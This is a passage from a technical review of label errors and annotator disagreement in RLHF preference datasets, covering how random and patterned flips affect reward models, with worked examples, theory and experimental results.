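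As a more independent check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and compared its labels with the original ones in groups of 500. The labels agreed on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest. Many of the most strongly contradicted labels therefore look wrong by this check too. But just below zero, a label is almost as likely to match GPT-4's as not, so the 25% of labels with a negative preference strength can't all be counted as errors.

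### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

Some labels are wrong even though the annotator judged the response correctly. UltraFeedback contains responses from many language models, with scores and written critiques from GPT-4. Developers turn it into preference pairs by marking a response with a high score as preferred. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the preferred responses by rating and found that some of the top-rated ones were plainly bad and had negative critiques from GPT-4.

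The cause was a bug in the overall score, which dvsrepo (2023) explained on GitHub in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. Responses that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the dataset with high scores such as 7.5, 8 or 10. In the company's early experiments, replacing the overall score with a different measure seemed to produce a better model.

This bug affects the pairs that should be easiest to label. A response that deserves a 1 will usually be far worse than its competitor, so the bug resembles the "irrational" labeller in Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments, which reversed preferences between the pairs with the largest reward gaps. The first view has the most support for errors of this kind. A second opinion from GPT-4 on the same responses would not have changed the faulty scores, but they could be recognised from the written critiques.

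By contrast, the suspect labels that remain unexplained in HH and UltraFeedback look less systematic. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, the classifier's disagreements with the labels were concentrated in pairs of similar length, which the paper considers the most subjective. A manual check of its most confident disagreements found no consistent pattern. On a third dataset, Nectar, the disagreements were associated with a difference in length, which the paper attributes to the dataset. A manual check could easily miss a subtle pattern, but the HH and UltraFeedback results fit the second view, that errors are scattered across close pairs, better than the UltraFeedback bug does.

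### Disagreement without error

Many apparent outliers may be sincere preferences that most labellers don't share. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels for each pair, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so the diverging pairs were not all near-ties.

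The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
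| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The last row covers false or broken content in the responses, where an annotator is most likely to have made a mistake. Multiplying that row's percentage by the share of diverging pairs gives about 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5.8% in HelpSteer2. These figures are only a rough guide to the error rate, because they leave out careless clicks and mistakes made by every annotator of a pair, and they include cases where an annotator noticed a flaw but thought it minor. The samples were also small, with categories developed on 100 pairs from each dataset and tested on 50 more.

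Deleting every diverging pair would remove about 3,900 comparisons from MultiPref and 2,900 from HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, many of these compare different kinds of refusal. Small changes to the data on refusals can have large effects, as the reweighting of the Skywork data showed. Deleting the pairs would also make people's preferences about length and formatting look more uniform than they are, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would probably be overconfident. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original public release of HelpSteer2 already excluded pairs with high disagreement.

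Some of the labels that Fujisawa and colleagues identified as flipped are also open to dispute. In one example, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and the annotator prefers the less informative of two responses. The researchers call this label flipped because the other response is more helpful. But HH is also meant to train models to be harmless, and by that standard the annotator may have chosen correctly.

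GPT-4 scored each response in UltraFeedback separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a widely used version of the dataset reduces these scores to a single preference label. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) argues that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, this label has to favour one of them. Whether a label is wrong may therefore depend on which of the two a developer puts first.

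Not all disagreement reflects a real preference, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. When researchers asked the same people the same political questions months later, many gave essentially unrelated answers. A reward model can usefully learn the weak preference of an annotator who picks response A over B in 75% of contexts, but it should not learn patterns that arise because an annotator's choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

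Comparing different annotators' labels cannot distinguish a stable minority taste from a random answer, so researchers need to ask the same annotator about the same pair more than once. Repetition still does not show whether annotators interpret the question the same way. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently while judging something different from a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

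Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent annotators matter in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistent answers leaned systematically in particular directions, whereas purely random answers would mostly have added scatter around the average or pulled it towards the middle of the scale. At least some of the noise in human feedback is therefore systematic error, which collecting more labels from the same annotators would not average out.

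## How patterned errors turn the decision boundary

Annotators who favour long answers tend to make errors in the same direction. Even a few such errors can change how a reward model ranks responses, whereas random label flips mostly shrink its margins. A dataset with two features can show why, because we can then calculate the fitted weights by counting labels.

### Twenty flips, two outcomes

Suppose each response has a quality and a length, and the reward we want to learn depends only on quality. In each of 100 pairs, the better response is one unit higher in quality. It is also one unit longer in 50 pairs and one unit shorter in the other 50, so the labelled differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively. The margin is the quality weight plus the length weight in the first group, and the quality weight minus the length weight in the second.

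The model has two weights, so it can fit any pair of margins for the two groups. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each group's margin therefore equals the log-odds of its labels. With 10% random flips, split evenly, each group has 45 correct labels and 5 wrong ones. Both margins are log(45/5) = 2.20, which gives a quality weight of 2.20 and a length weight of 0. With 20% random flips, both margins are log(40/10) = 1.39, so the quality weight falls to 1.39 and the length weight stays at 0. The additional random flips shorten the reward vector but don't change its direction.

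Suppose 10 more labels are flipped in the dataset with 10 wrong labels, all on pairs whose better response is shorter. The pairs whose better response is longer keep their margin of 2.20. The pairs whose better response is shorter now have 35 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, so their margin falls to log(35/15) = 0.85. The quality weight is half the sum of the two margins, 1.52, and the length weight is half their difference, 0.67. The reward vector and the decision boundary therefore turn by arctan(0.67/1.52), or 24 degrees.

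The last column of the table gives the predicted probability that a response wins when it is one unit better than its competitor but three units shorter.

| Wrong labels (better response longer / shorter) | Fitted weights (quality, length) | Turn of the boundary | Better by 1, shorter by 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 / 5 | (2.20, 0) | 0° | 90% |
| 10 / 10 | (1.39, 0) | 0° | 80% |
| 20 / 20 | (0.41, 0) | 0° | 60% |
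| 5 / 15 | (1.52, 0.67) | 24° | 38% |
| 1 / 9 | (2.70, 1.19) | 24° | 30% |

Forty evenly spread label errors leave the decision boundary unchanged, but ten errors turn it by 24 degrees if nine of them fall in one group.

This damage is easy to miss because, with 5 and 15 wrong labels, the model still ranks all 100 training pairs in the true order and would do the same on a test set of similar pairs. It fails only when the better response is shorter by more than about 2.3 times its lead in quality. RLHF pushes the language model toward such cases because it rewards anything that raises the score. In the last column, the longer, worse response scores 0.50 higher than the better one. At a penalty β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the worse response's odds against the better one by exp(0.50/0.1), or about 150.

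### Why more labels do not help

Random flips rarely split evenly between the two groups. If 20 of 100 pairs are flipped at random, a split of 8 and 12 is typical, and it turns the boundary by 10 degrees. With 2,000 flips in 10,000 pairs, a typical split is 980 and 1,020, and the turn is about 1 degree. Adding pairs doesn't reduce the turn from a patterned error, which is 24 degrees if 10% of the labels in one group and 30% in the other are wrong.

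Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress, for instance from reviewing harmful content, may shift what annotators reward. If stressed states are common and push judgements the same way, averaging does not remove the shift, even when annotators work independently. Shared working conditions would also make their errors correlated, so each new label would add less information. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a way to audit for it, but does not measure the effect.

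Random flips may also affect a real reward model's direction more than the example implies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the rewards followed response length more closely when more labels had been swapped at random.

### What a flipped label adds to the gradient

For a linear reward, a short calculation shows which errors turn the vector. A pair with labelled difference d and margin m pushes the vector by σ(−m)d. Flipping its label reverses the signs of both d and m, so the push becomes −σ(m)d. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the change is exactly −d, whatever the model currently predicts for that pair. To first order, a set of flips therefore moves the fitted vector by

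change in ŵ ≈ −H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ d, summed over the flipped pairs,

where H is the curvature matrix from the influence formula. The effect depends on how many pairs have flipped labels and on their average labelled difference.

In the example with 10 wrong labels, H is 0.09 in both directions. If ten more flips are split evenly between pairs whose better response is longer and pairs whose better response is shorter, their labelled differences sum to (10, 0), so they reduce only the quality weight. If all ten are on pairs whose better response is shorter, the sum is (10, −10), and the formula predicts that the quality weight falls by 1.11 and the length weight rises by 1.11. The exact change in each weight is 0.67, so the formula predicts the correct direction but overestimates the size.

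Developers who have re-examined a sample of their labels can average the labelled differences of the pairs found to be wrong and compare that with the average over the whole sample. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the errors have a pattern. The comparison depends on the quality of the features, and it needs trustworthy second labels, which the annotators who made the original errors can't supply.

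### How far a small share of errors can turn the boundary

In the example, someone chose the errors by hand. In worst-case theory, the damage an adversary can do with a given share of wrong labels depends heavily on what one assumes about the data.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves that, without assumptions about the data, any share of wrong labels, however small, can make a boundary fitted with any convex loss misclassify almost everything. Its example puts a few wrong labels far from the boundary and all the correct ones very close to it. The earlier example of ten outliers against a hundred clean pairs has the same structure.

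The error is limited if most pairs are clearly separated. Suppose no labelled difference is longer than 1, and some reward vector of length B gives all but a share ν of the pairs a margin m of at least 1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is then zero on the well-separated pairs and at most B + 1 on the others, so its average is at most (B + 1)ν. A misranked pair has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the vector that minimises the hinge loss misranks at most a share (B + 1)ν of the pairs. Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two. With B = 20 and 1% wrong labels, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 21%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 10.5%.

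In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) study data that is spread out more naturally. Their boundary passes through the origin, as a reward model's does. They assume that the data has light tails and that its projection onto any two dimensions covers the area around the origin without gaps or extreme concentrations. Here ν is the smallest share of labels that any such boundary contradicts. Earlier work showed that, under similar conditions, the logistic loss leads to an error of at most order √ν. Ji and colleagues construct a dataset on which the error is of that order, even with unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss. At that rate, a hundredfold cut in wrong labels reduces the error only about tenfold.

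Their construction has two features, and the true order depends only on the first. More than half of the data is spread evenly over a disc. A share ν of the data has wrong labels and sits in two small patches. These patches limit the length of the reward vector to roughly 1/√ν, because a longer vector would make the loss on them too large. The construction also includes a pair of thin strips of correctly labelled data, of width √ν, along the true boundary. The strips represent near-ties on the first feature in which the better response also scores higher on the second.

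If the vector could grow without limit, the near-ties' margins would become large and these pairs would stop pushing on it. Because its length is capped, their margins stay modest and they keep pushing it towards the second feature. The rest of the data balances that push only when the vector has turned by an angle of order √ν. Correctly labelled pairs therefore cause much of the turn, although the wrong labels also push in that direction. Long and Servedio's construction works in a similar way.

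The square-root result describes a worst case and is a poor forecast of the actual error, partly because its constant is so small. The theorem covers ν up to 1% and shows that the error is at least √ν/(60π), which is only 0.05% at ν = 1%. Every boundary contradicts at least a share ν of the labels, so the bound adds information only when ν is below about 0.003%, or fewer than three wrong labels in 100,000. The true error in the construction may be larger, but the theorem doesn't give it.

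Real preference data also lies outside the theorem's range. Here ν counts every label that the best linear boundary contradicts, including sincere labels on close comparisons. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained disagreed with about 30% of held-out labels, so ν is probably far above 1%. At ν = 25%, the square root is 50%, and a limit of that order is too loose to be informative.

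The construction also depends on the strips having sharp edges. Ji and colleagues prove that if the density of the data changes smoothly with direction, as it does for a normal distribution, the logistic loss has an error close to proportional to ν. Halving the number of wrong labels chosen by an adversary then roughly halves the harm they do. Without smoothness, a second round of training achieves nearly the same error. It starts from the logistic solution and uses the loss max(0, −m), which is zero for every pair the model already ranks as labeled. This fits the explanation above, since correctly ranked near-ties no longer affect the vector. The theorems assume fixed features, so they apply most directly to a score layer trained on a frozen language model.

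### Comparisons that nobody labelled

In the two-feature example, the model misranks a kind of pair that never appeared in the training data. Its labelled difference is a combination of the two that did:

(1, −3) = 2 × (1, −1) − (1, 1).

The unlabelled pair's margin is therefore twice the second group's margin minus the first group's, or 2 × 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50. The ten extra flips lowered the second group's margin by 1.35 and the unlabelled pair's margin by 2.70.

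Errors can also travel through chains of comparisons. Because each response has a single reward, A's margin over B is A's margin over C plus C's margin over B. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, write this in terms of probabilities. If A beats C with probability p and C beats B with probability s, the implied probability that A beats B is

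1 / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p·s)).

In the paper's example, s is 0.02, so C almost always loses to B. If p is 0.9999, A's margin over C is 9.21 and C's margin over B is −3.89. These sum to 5.32, so A should beat B with probability 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) If p is 0.9801, about two percentage points lower, the first margin drops to 3.90, the two almost cancel, and the implied probability falls to 0.50.

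Flipping 2% of the labels that compare A with C is enough to cause this change. Flipping 4% of them brings the implied probability down to 33%, so that B now outranks A, although every label comparing B with C is intact. If the 2% of flips strike both comparisons equally, C's margin over B shrinks too, and A still beats B with probability 67%. For a chain of two comparisons, equal flip rates below one half always preserve the implied order. (The four-response example in the section on random errors had a chain of three, and there the order could change.)

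The implied probability r changes r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p)) times as fast as the observed probability p. This factor is large when the observed preference is nearly certain and the implied one is close to a toss-up. For example, it is about 22 when the two observed probabilities are p = 0.99 and s = 0.02. Such cases are rare if the observed probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula gives a factor above 2 for about 7% of combinations and above 10 for about 0.3%. Preference data on safety may contain more of these cases, since nearly everyone rejects certain responses.

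Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with DPO on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99% of the labels favoured the first animal over the second. The share favouring the second over the third ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no label compared the first with the third. They asked each trained model for its preferences 200 times. Small changes in the data sometimes moved a learned preference from near 0 to near 1. But some of the jumps occurred where the formula doesn't predict them, which the researchers attribute to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The experiment supports the general claim that small changes in training labels can abruptly change a model's preferences, but it gives weaker support to the formula.

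In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, so few comparisons form literal chains. Shared features link comparisons instead, as quality and length did for the unlabelled pair above.

### When annotators want different things

Sincere disagreement among annotators can also produce patterns in the labels. A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss must still give each response a single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted reward function then ranks responses by Borda count, or average win rate. Their appendix gives an example in which this ranking contradicts the majority's preference.

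Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Response B has a value of 3 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest. Response C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value, and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. But B's average win rate is 65%, because 40% of annotators prefer it to A and 90% prefer it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to these preferences therefore gives B the highest reward.

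| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

Even with unlimited data and no false labels, the model predicts the wrong majority on the first comparison, between A and B. A method that deleted every label that the model gives a probability below one half would therefore delete the majority's labels on this comparison and keep the minority's.

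Here again, labels on one comparison decide another, since the labels comparing B with C determine whether A or B ranks first. A and B tie if B's share against C falls from 90% to 80%, so A would take first place if slightly more than 10% of annotators falsely claimed to prefer C to B. Supporters of A therefore have a reason to lie about B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known for giving voters this incentive.

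The result also depends on which responses the developer collects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's Borda count as its probability of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Under that definition, B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses, and A comes first if it makes up less. Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so a developer could change the ranking of A and B by sampling more paraphrases of C. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close. A developer could instead replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win,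 which puts A first but discards the size of each majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model still ranks responses by average value when people disagree, provided that individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that this distribution meets mild conditions. In the example, the ranking goes wrong because people disagree much more about A than about B or C.

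They also tested conflicting aims using Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt largely indicates which standard applies, so a reward model can learn both. To remove this link, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard, then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B. They tested these models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers, each paired with one safe and one unsafe response.

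| Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both helpfulness and safety labels preferred the unsafe response for a quarter of the prompts. Many of the labels that caused this may have been correct by the standard the labeller was using, but a developer who cares mainly about safety would treat the helpfulness labels on these prompts as patterned errors. The relabelling affects how far the result extends, because a flexible model can keep the two standards apart if the prompt shows which one applies.

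### Overruling a unanimous preference

Under Borda count, if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher average win rate and so the higher reward. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, for a class of convex losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, a fitted linear reward reverses a unanimous preference on some datasets. In their setting, each annotator ranks all the responses by their own linear reward, so their judgements are consistent and a linear model could represent any one annotator's ranking.

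The failure arises because all margins depend on the same weights. Directions in which many pairs differ, or differ by a lot, have the most influence on the fit, and a unanimous pair may differ in a direction that has little influence. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Ge and colleagues designed a voting-based rule for linear rewards that always respects unanimity, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

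The two-feature example behaves similarly. If we add one correctly labelled pair to the dataset with 5 and 15 wrong labels, and the better response in that pair is one unit better and three units shorter, the refitted model gives it only a 46% chance of being preferred, even though nothing in the data directly contradicts the label. With two such pairs, the chance rises to 52% and the model ranks the two responses correctly. Each of these pairs has more leverage on the length weight than an ordinary pair does. A few correct labels on pairs where quality and length conflict sharply can therefore partly reverse the effect of many patterned errors, provided the developer knows which feature the errors follow.

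## What controlled label-flipping experiments found

In most preference datasets, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore study the effect of wrong labels by reversing a known share of them, training a model on the result and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. These flips are in addition to any errors the dataset already contains.

### A small loss of accuracy

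In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on ordinary reward models. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the 160,800 HH training pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on all the pairs for one epoch. Wu repeated each condition with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested the models on 8,552 held-out pairs with their original labels.

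Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 points, and flipping 20% lowered it by 2.5. Flipping 50% left the labels with no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing. Wu also counted the test pairs on which the corrupted model reversed the clean model's ranking. Combining that count with the change in accuracy shows how many pairs became wrong and how many became right, judged by the test labels.

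| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Newly wrong | Newly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | 44% | 31% | 13% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked one test pair in nine differently than it did with clean labels, but accuracy hardly changed because about as many pairs became correct as became incorrect. The second view, that random errors leave the ranking intact, therefore holds better for average accuracy than for individual pairs. However, two models trained on the same clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, and Wu doesn't report how many.

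Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a random fraction η of the test labels is wrong, a true accuracy drop of x points is measured as (1 − 2η)x points. With 20% of the test labels wrong, the measured drop of 0.9 points would correspond to a true drop of 1.5 points.

### Shrinking margins and a growing reliance on length

The average reward margin on the test pairs fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and estimated that the margin halves when 16.3% of the labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

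The formula for random flips predicts that margins will halve at a flip rate between these two figures. The predicted rate is 20% for a clean margin of 2 and 23% for a clean margin of 1, and above 25% every margin should shrink by more than half. DeBERTa's margins halved at a lower flip rate than predicted, and Gemma's at a higher one. The formula assumes unlimited labels and a fully trained model, whereas these models saw each pair once. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture, pre-training and learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

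The changes in the model's predictions were consistent with the second view. With no labels flipped, 39% of the test predictions were both confident and correct. With 50% flipped, almost none were, but the share that were confident and wrong did not rise, so the model had become unsure rather than learning the opposite of what people prefer.

The growing influence of response length fits the second view less well. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped, so the share of variation in rewards explained by length grew from under 3% to over 8%. If random flips had only shortened the reward vector, this correlation would not have changed. Length may have gained influence because it is easy to learn from noisy labels, while subtler signs of quality need more data.

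Wu also cites a larger rise, from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% flips, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the rewards themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation at 50% flips was 0.15. The 0.39 is still striking, because labels that are half wrong contain no information about length. The tendency to order responses by length must come from somewhere else, perhaps from how the pre-trained model represents text.

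### Graded preferences

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested noisy labels on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a loss designed for graded preferences. The training data, HelpSteer2, grades each comparison on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In one set of runs, *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced between 25% and 100% of the grades with random ones.

A random grade reverses the preference only three times in seven. It keeps the right direction equally often, and one time in seven it is a tie. The second column of the table converts the replacements into an approximate flip rate among the labels that are not ties.

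| Grades replaced | Approximate flip rate | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A model trained with about a third of its preferences reversed kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing on RewardBench. This is a larger drop than Wu found with 30% of labels flipped, but the experiments used different models, loss functions and test sets.

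In another set of runs, the researchers moved grades up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every grade. They take this as evidence of robustness, though these runs did not test reversed preferences.

These runs are more useful for showing how much the results vary by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 80.4% with the original grades, 72.6% when 75% of the grades had moved and 88.1% when all of them had. Since no preference was reversed in any of these runs, swings of several points in a single category probably mean little. Chance may also explain a hint that noise increases reliance on style. With half the grades replaced at random, accuracy rose on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where style favours the better response, and fell on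 the Hard ones, but with 75% replaced, it was below its original level on both.

The training curves are also relevant to the third view, that large models memorise wrong labels. When all the grades were random, the model's fit to its own training data barely improved over five epochs. With 8 billion parameters, the model had ample capacity to memorise fewer than 9,000 grades, but it did not memorise them under ordinary training settings.

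### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-N selection generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is the simplest way to test whether a damaged reward model leads to worse output, because it requires no further training. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 HH prompts with another language model, used each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model to select the best one, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on unflipped labels.

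With no flips, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%, where selection was no better than picking a response at random. The damaged models' own scores still rose with N, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first 32, even if the numbers are meaningless. A reward that rises with N is therefore no evidence that the responses are improving.

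Because the clean reward model is the judge, a model trained on flipped labels loses points whenever it disagrees with the clean model, even when it is right, while the clean model is judged by its own standard. The experiment therefore shows how much flips change a reward model's choices, but it may overstate how much they lower the true quality of the responses. Aouad and colleagues, who found that selection kept improving with more data despite noisy labels, avoided this problem by using a separate reward model both to label the pairs and to score the final choices.

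Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measured the damage on synthetic data with a known true reward. Ten-dimensional inputs stood in for prompts, each with two possible responses. The researchers trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons and calculated its regret, the true reward lost when the network scores the worse response higher. Each mistake adds more regret when the two responses are further apart in true reward.

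The researchers corrupted between 10% and 80% of the pairs by redrawing each preference probability at random between 40% and 60%. These probabilities average 50% whichever response is better, so the affected labels are no more informative than coin tosses, and corrupting 80% of the pairs amounts to a flip rate of 40%. Regret rose with the share of corrupted pairs and varied more between runs. Random errors therefore made this model's ranking less accurate, as one would expect with a limited number of labels.

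The paper's theory explains why clear preferences protect against this. If the best response nearly always leads by a wide margin, the upper bound on regret is proportional to the squared error of the learned rewards. Without that assumption, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error, so halving the squared error lowers the bound by only about a fifth. The bound falls this slowly because small reward errors are enough to reverse the many close comparisons.

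### Why accuracy gives little warning

A drop of 0.9 points is hard to notice without a clean model for comparison, because a single model's accuracy on 8,552 test pairs has a margin of error of about one point in either direction. Comparing the clean and corrupted models on each test pair is more sensitive. In Wu's experiment, a standard test of this kind detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped. But a developer whose labels are already corrupted has no clean model for this comparison.

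Accuracy also counts every pair equally, whereas selection depends on the few best responses. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and mediocre ones otherwise. Only about 2% of random pairs include exactly one excellent answer, so a reward model that always ranks excellent answers last loses at most two points of accuracy. Given 100 responses per prompt, a perfect reward model would choose an excellent answer for 63% of prompts, but this one would almost never choose one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that pairwise error cannot give a bound on the reward lost through selection that holds for all problems.

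Accuracy is still useful for comparing reward models built by different teams, which can differ by far more than a point or two. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted their results in best-of-N selection. Accuracy is less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* found that the result of RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the same benchmark was negatively correlated with how much reinforcement learning improved the language model.

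### Language models trained on noisy preferences

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reported the earliest systematic results on language models trained directly on noisy preferences. The researchers used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding helpfully to users in the HH dataset. They labelled the better response in each training pair using an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whose preferences they treated as correct, and then added errors to between 5% and 50% of the labels. After training, they used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's.

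Each additional 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random.

The formula for random flips would produce a curve of this shape. Flips multiply the margin on close pairs by 1 − 2ε, so raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining margin, and raising it from 40% to 45% removes half. The increase from 40% to 45% also quadruples the number of labels needed to find the better response in a close pair.

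Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage by raising β, which holds the trained model closer to its starting point. This generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. That also fits the second view, because a model whose margins have shrunk is already moving too little. But win rates count narrow and overwhelming wins equally, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost performance came from smaller margins and how much from wrong rankings.

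### Robots trained on reversed preferences

The "irrational" labeller in Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments made the opposite error, reversing the clearest pairs. The researchers tested their own method, R3M, and the standard loss under the same conditions. The table again shows performance as a fraction of that reached with the true reward.

| Robot | Loss | 6.25% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
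| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R3M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Standard | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R3M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Standard | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R3M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but it did not prevent the collapse at 25%. HalfCheetah's improvement there, from 0.09 to 0.21, is about one standard error given the variation across the ten runs. The tuning also favoured R3M. For each condition, Bukharin and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-performing robot, and they tried nine times as many combinations for R3M because they also tuned its parameter λ.

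Errors on close pairs also reduced the robots' performance. A second labeller erred mostly on near-ties, and more often as its temperature τ rose. With this labeller, HalfCheetah's performance under the standard loss fell from 0.96 at τ = 1 to 0.79 at τ = 3, and Ant scored only 0.67 at τ = 2 and 0.53 at τ = 3. With unlimited labels, raising τ would only shrink the margins uniformly, which should hardly affect these robots. The decline therefore suggests that the noise also damaged the ranking, presumably because the reward model had too few labels to average it out.

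R3M helped more here, raising Ant's performance to 0.85 at τ = 2 and 0.66 at τ = 3, although these errors are not the rare, extreme outliers its theory was designed for. The paper doesn't report what share of labels this second labeller got wrong, so the results don't show which kind of error does more harm at the same error rate.

### Does the type of error matter?

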